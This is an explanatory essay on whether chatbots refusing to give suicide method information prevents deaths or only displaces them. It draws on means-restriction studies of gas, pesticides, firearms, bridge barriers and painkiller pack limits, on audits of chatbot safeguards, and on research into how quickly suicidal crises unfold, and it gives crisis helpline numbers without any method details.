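# Does refusing to give chatbot users suicide method information prevent deaths, or only displace them?

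## What a refusal is meant to prevent

Some people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are thinking about suicide. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to MedBound Times' *Over a Million ChatGPT Users Discuss Suicide Each Week, Reveals OpenAI Report*. Companies usually train their chatbots to decline when someone asks how to end their life, so that a person in danger doesn't learn something that would make an attempt more likely or more deadly. The standard objection is that people can find the same information through a web search, so refusals only change where they find it and don't prevent deaths.

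A reader in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or, elsewhere, find a local service through findahelpline.com.

### What can follow when a chatbot declines

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a method during a suicidal crisis, the period of minutes to days in which a person is close to acting on suicidal thoughts. Suppose also that a direct answer, one that supplies the specific information asked for, would lead to an attempt that night. If the chatbot declines, five things can happen instead.

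| After the refusal | The attempt | How it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person makes no attempt, then or later | Does not happen | Prevention |
| The person makes an attempt weeks or months later | Comes later | Prevention if the person survives it; otherwise the death has only moved in time |
| The person makes an attempt by a less deadly method | Takes another form | Prevention for anyone who survives because of the difference |
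| The person finds the information elsewhere and makes the same attempt | Stays the same | Displacement |
| The person makes an attempt by a deadlier method | Takes another form | Displacement, with added deaths |

People who argue about refusals often use different measures to judge a case in which someone still attempts suicide, but by a less deadly method. Someone who counts attempts will conclude that the refusal achieved nothing, while someone who counts deaths may conclude that it saved a life. The difference between these measures is case fatality, the share of suicidal acts that end in death: if 200 people act and 10 die, the case fatality is 5%.

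A calculation with invented numbers shows how the outcomes combine. Suppose 100 people would all attempt suicide after a direct answer, using a method with a case fatality of 40%, so 40 would die. After a refusal, 10 make no attempt, 30 switch to a method with a case fatality of 10%, and 60 find the information elsewhere and use the original method. Three of the 30 and 24 of the 60 die, which makes 27 deaths, 13 fewer than after a direct answer, even though 90 people still made an attempt. If 10 of the 60 had instead switched to a method with a case fatality of 80%, there would have been 31 deaths, and the refusals would have prevented nine.

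In general form, for a group of N people who ask,

deaths prevented = N × (Pa × Fa − Pr × Fr)

where Pa and Pr are the shares who make an attempt after an answer and after a refusal, and Fa and Fr are the average case fatalities of those attempts. In the first version of the example Pa is 1, Fa is 0.4, Pr is 0.9 and Fr is 0.3. A refusal can save lives by lowering the number of attempts or by lowering how often they kill. It can also raise either one, and then the result is negative.

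Unlike the people in the example, not everyone who asks a chatbot about suicide methods would act on the answer. Some are nurses, novelists or frightened parents, and many people with suicidal thoughts would not make an attempt whatever the chatbot told them. Their survival after a refusal is not evidence that the refusal worked. "No attempt" counts as prevention only if an answer would have led to an attempt, and nobody can observe that for a single person.

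### The comparison with bridges and barriers

Suicide researchers faced the displacement objection long before chatbots existed, in work on means restriction, which is making a method of suicide harder to reach or less deadly, such as by putting a barrier on a bridge. The objection is that a person stopped by the barrier might turn to another method (method substitution) or use the same method at another bridge (site displacement). *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012), a review in *The Lancet*, concluded that many people do not seek another method and that those who do tend to choose less lethal ones.

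Defenders of refusals rely on that finding, but a refusal, unlike a barrier, leaves physical access to a method unchanged. *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods* (2010), a review of theory and practice, distinguished physical access from cognitive availability, which is how readily a method comes to mind and seems usable. A film scene, for example, can raise cognitive availability for a viewer who had never considered the method it shows, without changing the viewer's physical access to it. A chatbot that withholds details can affect only cognitive availability. The review judged that limits on both physical and cognitive access can be effective where substitution is unlikely and psychological and social support accompanies the restriction.

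The first condition is a problem for chatbots because a user who is refused can close the chatbot and open a search engine. Getting the same information elsewhere after one source declines to give it can be called source substitution. Opening a second browser tab takes almost no time or effort, unlike walking to a second bridge. But the second source may be worse. A web page cannot answer follow-up questions or adapt to one reader's situation, and a person who has to piece an answer together may give up, get it wrong or see a helpline notice on the way.

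OpenAI accepts a version of the displacement argument in its own rules. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, lets a model translate or summarise sensitive text that the user supplies. OpenAI's reason is that the added risk is minimal when the user already has the content. The exception does not override other prohibitions, and a separate rule forbids the model to "encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI therefore relaxes its rules when the user supplies the text, but gives no such weight to the chance that a suicidal user could find the text elsewhere.

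### How chatbots come to refuse

Companies build refusals in several separate layers. The deepest is training, for which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses reinforcement learning. This rewards the model for replies that fit the company's idea of an appropriate answer, which draws on feedback from people and on material Anthropic generates itself. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions since early 2023. Written policies, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, tell staff and the public what behaviour the training should produce. The consumer app then adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) and classifiers, smaller programs that scan the conversation. OpenAI's classifiers can block a reply, while Anthropic's bring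 up a banner with crisis services.

The safeguards that an app adds to a model's training matter a good deal. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five models through both the consumer website and the programming interface that developers use to build the models into their own products. They sent each question 100 times per model and route. On the questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk, 24.8% of replies through the programming interface were direct answers, compared with 4.6% on the consumer sites. Training alone therefore stopped about three quarters of the direct answers, and the consumer sites stopped most of the rest. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the classifiers, and across all 30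 questions Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often on its consumer site.

OpenAI also acknowledged in the same 2025 post that its safeguards can weaken over a long exchange, so a chatbot that first pointed a user to a hotline might, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later effort to make the model use more context, including short notes on earlier signs of danger that carry over from one conversation to the next. The model can then refuse an ordinary-looking question from a user who spoke of suicide last week, while still answering it for everyone else. If this works, it concentrates refusals on the people for whom they could matter.

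Chatbots also differ in what they decline. Some leave out only the method details and deal with the rest of the request, which OpenAI calls safe completion, while others will not discuss suicide at all. Meta announced in 2025 that it would block its chatbots from talking to teenagers about suicide and have them point to expert resources instead (BBC, *Meta to stop its AI chatbots from talking to teens about suicide*). By 2026 its emphasis had shifted, and it wanted replies that acknowledge a teenager's feelings and do not shut the conversation down too abruptly (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*). Parents can choose a stricter setting that makes the chatbot decline a wider range of prompts.

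A chatbot can withhold method information through a bare refusal or through supportive withholding, and the two can feel very different to the user. A bare refusal declines the request and offers at most a helpline number: "I can't help with that. Please call 988." Supportive withholding also leaves out the method details, but it continues the conversation and helps the person reach support. Such a reply might express concern, give the number and ask what has happened today. OpenAI favours supportive withholding. Its example reply to a request for methods declines, gives crisis contacts and invites the user to keep talking, and the company tells its models to "never change or quit the conversation" when a user raises mental health. It also lists as a violation telling a user who discloses suicidal thoughts little more than to find a therapist or call a hotline.

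The distinction between supportive withholding and bare refusal makes it harder to count lives saved. If people who receive supportive withholding fare better than people who receive a direct answer, the reason could be the missing details, the support, or both. A bare refusal better isolates the effect of the missing details, but it may also cause harm. Cantor and colleagues warn that a chatbot that will not engage may leave a person without any resources.

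### The missing trial

As of December 2026, nobody has published a trial that randomly assigns users to a refusal or a direct answer and counts the deaths in each group, which would be the obvious way to settle the question. In *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) searched six databases for studies from January 2020 to December 2025 and found 29 papers that met their criteria. Twenty were purely audits, in which researchers send a chatbot prepared messages and grade its replies. The reviewers called for research on how the replies affect people, with follow-up in real-world or clinical settings.

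Later work has mostly refined the audit. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) mainly measured how many times, up to ten, a user could turn down outside help before the chatbot stopped recommending it. The research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in suicidal or psychotic states, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Cantor and colleagues counted direct answers. All of these studies measure the chatbot's behaviour. Some evidence covers patients, but it concerns whole products. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a narrative review of 11 studies, reports "meaningful efficacy" for chatbots that clinicians designed for the purpose. That finding is about a treatment programme and does not show what happens when a general chatbot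 withholds one piece of information.

The trial is unlikely to take place. Researchers would have to give method details to people in a suicidal crisis, which no ethics committee could be expected to approve. If one in 1,000 people in the answer group would die during follow-up and a refusal cut that risk by a quarter, the trial would also need about 220,000 people in each group to meet the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the 5% significance level). In a comparison of bare refusal with supportive withholding, neither group would get the details, so the study would be easier to defend but could not show what effect the details have.

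A natural experiment might come closer to answering the question. In a natural experiment, researchers study a change that wasn't made for research, such as a new law, by comparing outcomes before and after it or between places. A company that tightened its filters on a known date would create one. But Cantor and colleagues note that chatbot websites update "silently and frequently", so outsiders seldom know the date. They would also still have to link deaths to users.

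That leaves indirect evidence, and each kind bears on a different part of the calculation. Records from places that restricted a physical method show how often people substitute another. Accounts from people who survived a suicide attempt suggest how long a crisis lasts, and therefore whether the minutes a refusal adds could matter at all. Hospital and death records provide case fatality rates. Studies of news coverage and online searches come closest to the case of a refusal, since they deal with information rather than physical access. They bear on source substitution, where a refusal looks least like a barrier on a bridge.

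## What happened when physical means were restricted

When a government bans a poison or a city puts a barrier on a bridge, deaths by that method or at that place usually fall, often steeply. To test the displacement objection, researchers have to find out how many people then die by another method or at another place.

### How researchers measure substitution

Death records usually give the method, so researchers can set the fall in one method against the change in all the others:

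substitution share = rise in deaths by other methods ÷ fall in deaths by the restricted method

Suppose a country records 50 suicides a year by one method and 100 by all others. It restricts the first method, and a few years later the figures are 20 and 106. Suicides by the restricted method have fallen by 30 and those by other methods have risen by 6, so the share displaced to other methods is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. If nothing else changed, the restriction now prevents 24 deaths a year. At a share of 100% it would prevent none, and above 100% it would increase total suicides.

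The share counts deaths, so it can be low even when nearly everyone switches methods. If the restricted method killed half of those who used it, the 30 missing deaths correspond to 60 attempts. If all 60 people switch to a method that kills one in ten, six die, and the share is again 20%. Something like this seems to have happened in Samoa. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* (2010) reports that suicides there rose when one pesticide was introduced and fell after it was banned, while suicide attempts did not follow that pattern.

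The calculation's weak point is its assumption that nothing else changed. Suicide rates also shift with unemployment, medical care and many other factors, but the formula counts every change in other methods as an effect of the restriction. When researchers disagree about substitution, it is often because they disagree about what would have happened without the restriction.

### Domestic gas

In the early 1960s the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating was poisonous, and it accounted for more than two fifths of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers began to remove the poisonous component in 1958 and later switched to natural gas, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Norman Kreitman described the result in 1976, and *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the rates. For every 100 suicides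 in 1962–63 there were 67 in 1970–71. On that scale, gas deaths fell from 43 to 7, while deaths by all other methods rose from 57 to 60. The rise in other deaths offset about 8% of the fall in gas deaths (the substitution share).

The fall in gas deaths became the best-known case for means restriction, but accounts of it often leave out the rise in other methods. *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) separated the records for 1950 to 1975 by age and sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in overdose deaths partly offset the fall in gas deaths. Among older men, overdose deaths rose only modestly. The national average had hidden these differences in how much people may have switched methods.

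Some of those overdose deaths may have had nothing to do with gas. Lim and colleagues point out that the gas conversion coincided with wider access to psychiatric medicines, which were much more toxic than their modern replacements. Death records cannot show whether a woman who died of an overdose in 1970 would have used gas ten years earlier, or was at risk only because she had been prescribed one of these medicines.

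Other countries also converted their gas supplies, and Lim and colleagues give rates before and after the conversion for many of them. The shares below come from applying the formula to four of those pairs.

| Place and years | Change in gas suicides | Change in all suicides | Substitution share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −83% | −33% | 8% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −95% | −10% | 77% |
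| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −97% | +31% | 251% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | −52% | −18% | −115% |

The Dutch and Swiss figures are not believable as effects of the conversion. The Dutch figure would mean that each gas death prevented led to two and a half deaths by other methods, and the Swiss figure would mean that restricting gas also prevented deaths that had no connection with gas. Gas had accounted for about a fifth of Dutch suicides and a sixth of Swiss ones, so ordinary changes in the number of suicides by other methods were enough to outweigh any substitution that took place.

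Scotland is harder to explain away because gas had accounted for 46% of suicides there, slightly more than in England and Wales. But the Scottish comparison runs to 1975, and a longer interval includes more unrelated change as well as more gradual switching to other methods. A longer interval also changes the result for England and Wales. Lim and colleagues aimed to compare the year before each gas conversion with a year ten years after it, and found that suicides by other methods rose by 28%. If gas made up 43% of suicides at the start, that rise equals roughly 40% of the original gas suicides. The conversion probably still saved many lives in England and Wales, but the claim that almost nobody switched depends on the years compared.

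### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, about 47 per 100,000 people, and around 80% of the deaths were pesticide poisonings. The government had been banning the most toxic products in stages, and by 2005 the suicide rate had roughly halved. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* found that one other method became more common, to a degree that varied with age and sex, but the rise was small compared with the fall in poisonings.

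A second round of bans, phased in between 2008 and 2011, shows how much the share of the decline offset by other methods depends on the baseline. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to track suicide rates afterward. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1, offsetting about 5% of the decline.

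Knipe and colleagues then projected the 2001 to 2010 trends forward to 2015 and compared the projection with the actual figures. There were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected (range 574 to 1,389) and 394 more suicides by other methods, so the increase in other methods offset 42% of the decrease in pesticide suicides. The paper's text gives the increase as 645, but the 394 in its table fits better with its separate estimate of 495 fewer suicides overall.

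The two shares differ so much because deaths by other methods had been falling before the bans and then stopped falling. This looks like no change in the raw figures but a substantial rise compared with the projection. The projection is also a guess, since nobody knows whether the earlier decline would have lasted another five years. Fewer people died on either baseline, and Knipe and colleagues concluded that some substitution had probably occurred and that it was much smaller than the fall in pesticide deaths.

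### Were suicide rates falling anyway?

In several of these places the national suicide rate might have fallen without any restriction, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule this out. An interrupted time series is a stronger design because it estimates the trend before the restriction and tests whether the rate departed from that trend once the restriction began. Only four of the 62 studies in Lim and colleagues' review used this design, and all four were about medicines in England and Wales.

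A background decline in suicide makes the total fall look larger, and it can also hide a real rise in other methods, as it may have done in the raw Sri Lankan figures. A background increase, such as the Dutch one, can be mistaken for substitution. Timing helps to some extent in separating a restriction's effect from background trends. Knipe and colleagues note that Sri Lankan unemployment declined steadily through the period, and a steady decline is a poor explanation for a sudden drop in one kind of death.

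Better evidence comes from restrictions that affected only some people or some days. In the Israeli army, about 90% of suicides in 2003–2005 involved a firearm, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography*. In 2006 the army began requiring soldiers to leave their weapons on base when they went home for weekends. *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy* (Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2010) reports that the suicide rate then fell by 40%. Most of the decrease was in weekend firearm suicides, and the weekday rate did not change significantly.

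Weekday suicides should have fallen too if suicide had simply been becoming rarer among young Israelis, and should have risen if soldiers had only put off their attempts until they were back on base. *A military suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Force* (Shelef, Laur and colleagues, 2015) describes a wider programme the army was also running, with training, guidance and closer supervision. That programme may have contributed, but training and supervision would be expected to reduce weekday suicides as well. The main reservation is that suicides in one army are few enough that a small weekday rise could go unnoticed.

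Swiss soldiers keep their army guns at home, and a reform in 2003–2004 halved the number of soldiers. *Change in suicide rates in Switzerland before and after firearm restriction* (2013) compared men aged 18 to 43, whom the reform affected, with women of the same ages and with men aged 44 to 53. Suicide fell among the younger men and did not change significantly in either comparison group. Suicides by other methods offset an estimated 22% of the reduction in firearm suicides. Psychiatric News (2013) reported a small increase in one method but no significant rise in other methods taken together. The lead researcher, Thomas Reisch, told the magazine that the reform was not intended to prevent suicide, which makes it less likely that the reform was a response to a change in suicides already under way.

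These two studies are better evidence against the objection than the gas story, although both concern young men and guns. They suggest that a restriction alone can lower the total number of suicides, and that some of the people it affects still die by another method.

### A barrier with another bridge nearby

Displacement should be easiest when a similar alternative is nearby, which made Toronto a hard test of restriction. In 2003 the city finished a barrier on a bridge where about nine people a year had been dying by suicide, but other bridges were within walking distance. Two evaluations by overlapping teams reached nearly opposite conclusions.

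Sinyor and Levitt (2010), in the *BMJ*, compared the nine years before the barrier with the first four years after it. Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues (2017), in *Did the suicide barrier work after all?*, repeated the comparison with 11 years before and 11 years after. The table gives average suicides by jumping per year, adjusted for the city's growth.

| Place | First evaluation, before and after | Later evaluation, before and after |
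| --- | --- | --- |
| The bridge with the barrier | 9.3 → 0 | 9.0 → 0.1 |
| Other bridges | 8.7 → 14.2 | 9.6 → 10.0 |
| Other structures | 38.5 → 42.7 | 38.1 → 41.2 |
| Whole city | 56.4 → 56.6 | 57.0 → 51.3 |

In the first evaluation, the increases elsewhere add up to slightly more than the deaths prevented at the bridge, so site displacement looks complete. In the later evaluation, the increases add up to about 39% of the deaths prevented at the bridge. The rise at other bridges, which had been the clearest sign of displacement, had almost disappeared.

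Sinyor and colleagues suspect that newspapers caused the early rise. Toronto's main papers and magazines printed 207 articles about suicide at the bridge between 1998 and 2003, and each additional article was associated with about 1% more suicides from the city's bridges the following year. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The same articles were associated with fewer deaths from other structures and had no significant relationship with the city's total. Sinyor and colleagues partly blame articles expressing doubt that the barrier would work, but those articles had no significant effect on their own.

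Chance alone may explain this. The bridge accounted for nine of Toronto's roughly 57 suicides a year by the same method, so four years of data provide little evidence of whether those deaths were prevented or moved elsewhere. Even the 11-year fall in the city's total for that method, from 57.0 to 51.3 a year, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Suicides in Toronto by all other means also fell, from about 191 a year to 160. The total decline in the city's annual suicides was therefore around four times the number that had been occurring at the bridge, so the barrier can account for only a small part of it.

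Auckland removed the barrier from one of its bridges in 1996 and installed a better one in 2003. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a 2013 review, reports five suicides in five years with the old barrier, 19 in the years without one, and none in the first four years with the new one. A general trend is unlikely to have risen and fallen in step with these changes, so the barrier must have controlled deaths at that bridge. But the number of people who died by jumping across Auckland did not change, so it is unclear whether the barrier saved anyone. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, a 2023 Australian study, reports more encouraging results. Suicides at the bridge stopped after the barrier went up, the study found no evidence of an increase at other locations in the state of Victoria, and the state's overall rate of suicide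 by jumping fell.

### What the pooled barrier studies can and cannot show

Because single bridges involve so few deaths, researchers have pooled data across bridges. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 20 systematic reviews of means restriction, which cover 179 separate studies in 32 countries.

The best pooled estimate for barriers at jumping sites, which combines 12 studies, is a rate ratio of 0.09, meaning that the death rate at protected sites fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. The confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is 0.03 to 0.27, so a fall of less than 73% would fit the data poorly. The size of the effect varied a lot between studies, from large to very large.

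For other sites, a meta-analysis of seven studies found a rate ratio of 1.46, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 2.54. The best estimate is a 46% rise, but the data are compatible with anything from a 16% fall to a rise of more than 150%. The increase is not statistically significant, since the interval includes 1, which means no change. This does not show that there was no displacement.

Consider a hypothetical city with ten deaths a year at its best-known bridge and ten at all its other sites, where a barrier cuts the bridge deaths to one. If the true ratio for the other sites is 0.84, the city's total falls from 20 deaths to about nine. At 1.46 it falls to about 16, and at 2.54 it rises to about 26. A result that allows all three outcomes cannot prove displacement or rule it out.

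An earlier meta-analysis gives a firmer answer, though it rests on fewer studies. Jane Pirkis and colleagues reported in 2013 that barriers cut deaths at the protected sites by 86%, that deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%, and that deaths by jumping in the study cities fell by 28% overall. These percentages imply that the increase nearby equalled about 41% of the deaths prevented at the protected sites. On these figures, displacement was substantial, but the barriers still saved lives. Neither pooled figure for other sites counts people who switched to a completely different method.

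Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality. The rating describes how the reviews were conducted, so their conclusions may still be right. Two serious lapses are enough for this rating, and the most common were not registering a protocol in advance and not explaining why each excluded study was left out. Several of the reviews were done before such registration was common.

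Overlap between the reviews seems the more serious problem. Ten of them deal with jumping, but together they contain only 22 studies, and the same few bridges appear repeatedly. Because these reviews draw largely on the same evidence, their agreement does not amount to ten separate confirmations. All of the evidence comes from high-income countries.

### Medicines, and the trouble with small numbers

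In 1998 the United Kingdom limited the number of tablets that shops could sell in one pack of common painkillers. This is perhaps the restriction here closest to a chatbot's refusal, since the medicine stayed on sale and only became less convenient to buy. In figures that Lim and colleagues collected, suicides in England and Wales involving the main painkiller fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009. Steeg and colleagues report that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by between 11% and 31% in five of six studies, but that the early evidence on deaths was mixed and often covered only a year or two.

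These numbers are too small to be much use for measuring substitution. In their standard five-year comparison, Lim and colleagues found that suicides involving the painkiller fell by 40%, or about 60 deaths a year. The rate ratio for all other methods was 0.98, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.02. About 4,700 people a year were dying by other methods, so if all 60 people had switched and died, those deaths would have risen by only 1.3%, which is within the interval. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no substitution to complete substitution.

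Attempts to settle the question by combining many restrictions have a similar problem. Lim and colleagues reviewed studies of poisons in 26 countries, including gas, pesticides, vehicle exhaust and medicines, and had usable rates for 29 restrictions. Deaths by the restricted poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000, and deaths by all other methods fell by a median of 0.09. They then plotted one change against the other and fitted a line, reasoning that a slope of −1 would mean complete substitution. The slope was −0.06, with an interval of −0.25 to 0.14, and they concluded that changes in other methods were coincidental.

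The slope does not support such a strong conclusion. The published equation predicts the change in the restricted poison from the change in other methods, but a test for substitution should predict in the other direction. Changes in other methods varied about two and a half times as widely as changes in the restricted poison, and so much unrelated variation makes a line fitted in this direction nearly flat. A rough calculation from the reported spreads suggests that even complete substitution would give a slope of about −0.16, well inside the reported interval. The medians are more informative because they show that other methods did not rise in a typical case. Steeg and colleagues, who relied mainly on this review for their account of gas, nevertheless wrote that there was evidence of method substitution, since other methods had risen in eight of the 13 countries.

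### When people switch

The more believable estimates range from 5% to 42%. For England and Wales, the share is 8% or about 40%, depending on the interval. For the later Sri Lankan bans, it is 5% or 42%, depending on the baseline. The Swiss estimate is 22%, and Pirkis and colleagues' figures imply 41% for barriers. The Scottish estimate is much higher, at 77%. A reasonable guess for a new restriction on a common and very deadly method is between 5% and 40%, though a higher share would not be very surprising.

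*Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, a 2011 review, concluded that restriction works best where a method is popular, highly lethal, widely available and hard to replace with something similar. The clearest successes fit that description. Gas was in most British kitchens and pesticides were in many Sri Lankan farmhouses, and someone who lost either had nothing else as deadly so close to hand. Popularity also matters because a restriction can only prevent deaths that the method was causing. Partly for that reason, Nevarez-Flores, Pandey and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 12 earlier reviews, advise starting with the most common methods.

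Daigle (2005), in *Suicide Prevention Through Means Restriction*, gives two reasons why people may not switch to another method. Many prefer a particular method, and suicidal crises are often short. Daigle expected any shift to be partial and to happen over a longer period. The 2012 review in *The Lancet* found that people who do switch tend to choose something less deadly. Taiwan roughly fits the pattern of a slow shift. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* found no compensating rise in other methods between 1983 and 1993 while poisoning deaths fell sharply, but the country's overall suicide rate climbed after 1993. In Toronto, by contrast, suicides at other bridges rose early, and the increase then faded.

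People are more likely to substitute another method when a very similar one remains available. Lim and colleagues found that banning pesticides reduced deaths more reliably than rules that let licensed users keep buying them. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, the effect of substitution on total deaths depends on how deadly the restricted method and the alternative are, and on how determined the person is. Restricting one method does little to protect someone who has firmly decided to die and knows of another at least as deadly.

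Restricting an uncommon method prevents the fewest deaths. Steeg and colleagues describe a review of youth suicide in which firearm suicides fell after five of six policies to restrict guns, but suicides overall did not. The reviewers thought this might be because few young people in those countries used guns to begin with. The most worrying example is India, where pesticide suicides fell by 48% between 2001 and 2014, but another method grew so quickly that Lim and colleagues think the overall rate stayed level or rose. The Indian study gave no clear date for the pesticide bans, so we can't tell whether they pushed people towards the other method or it was spreading anyway.

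## How long people take to decide and to choose a method

Many people who survive a suicide attempt say they decided only minutes beforehand. That is one reason to expect a barrier or a ban to save lives, since the urge may pass before the person can reach another method. Defenders of refusals can make the same argument about withholding information. But a chatbot's answer can affect an attempt only if the person asks before acting and still has something to learn about how to do it. The effect of refusals therefore depends partly on when people choose a method, as well as when they decide to act.

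### Minutes, hours or years

The most widely quoted figure for the time between deciding to attempt suicide and doing so comes from *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001). Simon, Swann and colleagues interviewed 153 people in Houston, aged 13 to 34, after nearly lethal attempts, meaning that the person would probably have died without emergency treatment or had used a method that usually kills. Of those interviewed, 24% said less than five minutes had passed. Means Matter's *When?*, a Harvard web page, adds that another 47% said an hour or less. It credits that figure to the same study, but the article gives no figure for an hour.

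In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) questioned 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6% said their current suicidal thoughts had begun ten minutes or less before the attempt, and 74.4% said they had made the decision ten minutes or less before it. A smaller cluster of patients had had suicidal thoughts for at least a day.

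The two questions have different starting points. Suppose a woman first thinks of suicide at 17. Ten years later the thoughts return one evening, and she makes an attempt three hours after they return and ten minutes after deciding to. Ten years, three hours or ten minutes would each be a correct answer to how long it took. Two thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before, so for most of them the "first current thought" was not the first of their lives.

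The share of suicide attempts that count as impulsive can double depending on which period researchers measure. In *Correlates of proximal premeditation among recently hospitalized suicide attempters*, Bagge, Littlefield and Lee applied several definitions to the same 212 patients. They found that 42% had made an impulsive attempt based on how briefly they had contemplated suicide, and 85% based on how soon before the attempt they had decided to make it.

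Millner (2015), in *Clarifying the Pathway to Suicide*, looked at the steps people take between first thinking about suicide and attempting it. The vast majority of these steps happened within two weeks of the attempt, and most within 12 hours, although their order and timing varied widely between people.

A much larger set of hospital records shows a similar pattern in less detail. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* covers 2,274 people for whom staff knew when the suicidal thoughts had started. The thoughts had started on the day of the attempt for about 60% of them, between two and seven days before for 22%, and more than a week before for 19%.

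### The case against impulsive attempts

Anestis, Soberay and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Impulsivity and Suicidal Behavior*, argued that suicidal behaviour is "rarely if ever impulsive". They considered an attempt too frightening and painful to make without forethought. They proposed that impulsive people attempt suicide somewhat more often because impulsivity leads to more painful and frightening experiences, which reduce their fear of an attempt.

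Part of their evidence was a meta-analysis that, according to Psychiatric Times' *Impulsivity and Suicide Risk*, pooled 70 studies and found only a small link between an impulsive personality and suicidal behaviour. That finding has little bearing on how quickly people decide, because a cautious person can make a sudden decision. In the Innsbruck study, patients who acted within ten minutes were no more impulsive by temperament than those who took longer.

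*What Role Does Impulsivity Play in Suicide?*, from the team's research consortium, MSRC, reports that the less time people had spent thinking about an attempt, the less lethal it was. Simon and colleagues found that people who acted within five minutes had injuries as severe as everyone else's. But they had recruited only people whose attempts were nearly lethal, so their sample could hardly show whether quick attempts are usually less dangerous. If MSRC is right, quick decisions account for a smaller share of deaths than of attempts.

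Anestis and colleagues also objected that existing studies cannot detect episodic planning. A person may work out a plan during one crisis, put it aside when the crisis passes, and return to it months later. The later attempt looks sudden because the interviewer asks only about the few hours before it. Simon and colleagues similarly conceded that some people in their impulsive group might have chosen a method before deciding to attempt suicide.

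Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, tested this idea by following 2,744 patients from American military clinics for a year. Fifty-two reported suicidal behaviour, including attempts that they or someone else stopped at the last minute. Thirty of the 52 said that their suicidal thoughts or plans had begun on the same day as the behaviour or afterwards. Bryan and colleagues reasoned that if shelved plans explained these rapid cases, these 30 people should have been more likely than the others to have had earlier suicidal thoughts or behaviour. But 70% of them had such a history, compared with 77% of those whose crisis built up more slowly.

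This is weaker evidence against plans made earlier and set aside than it first appears, because the groups are tiny and someone can have an old plan without having a longer history than anyone else. Since 70% had been suicidal before, old plans could explain most of the rapid cases, but not the seven people who had never reported a suicidal thought before the episode.

Much of the dispute is about how to define an impulsive attempt. A systematic review of 179 papers sorted the criteria into four groups: how little time it took, whether the person had prepared shortly before, whether they had made a plan in the past year or ever, and other criteria. No risk factor was consistently related to impulsive attempts across all four. *Suicide and its relationship to aggression and impulsivity*, a 2025 review, describes the disagreement as unresolved and attributes it partly to the varied meanings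 of "impulsive".

Detailed interviews suggest that attempts often involve both a long build-up and a sudden decision. *The forever decision* (2024), based on interviews with survivors, found that the process often spans years and can include preparations made years in advance. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (2026), 12 of 15 people described their decision as sudden, and several accounts suggest that they still had doubts when they made it. A student in *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults* (2025) described attempts with "months of build-up" that then happened "kind of opportunistically but very planned". Someone like this has plenty of time to learn about methods, even if the final decision is quick.

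Other people may be able to detect the build-up to an attempt. Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* reports that a team led by the psychologist Matthew Nock forecast 75% of attempts before they occurred. This is compatible with quick decisions, because a person can be at high risk all week and still decide only in the last ten minutes.

### What survivors can tell us

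All the interview figures depend on memory, often of a time when the person was distressed or drunk. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that people may play down or exaggerate an attempt because they survived. Bryan and colleagues interviewed their patients six and 12 months after enrolment, and nine of the 52 gave dates for their suicidal thoughts or plans that fell after the suicidal behaviour. Some of those dates are probably wrong.

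Even the order of the questions can change the answers. Millner found that people who had attempted suicide rated themselves as more impulsive than people who had only thought about it, but only if they were asked about suicide before they were asked about impulsiveness. People who have just described an attempt may look for a trait that explains it.

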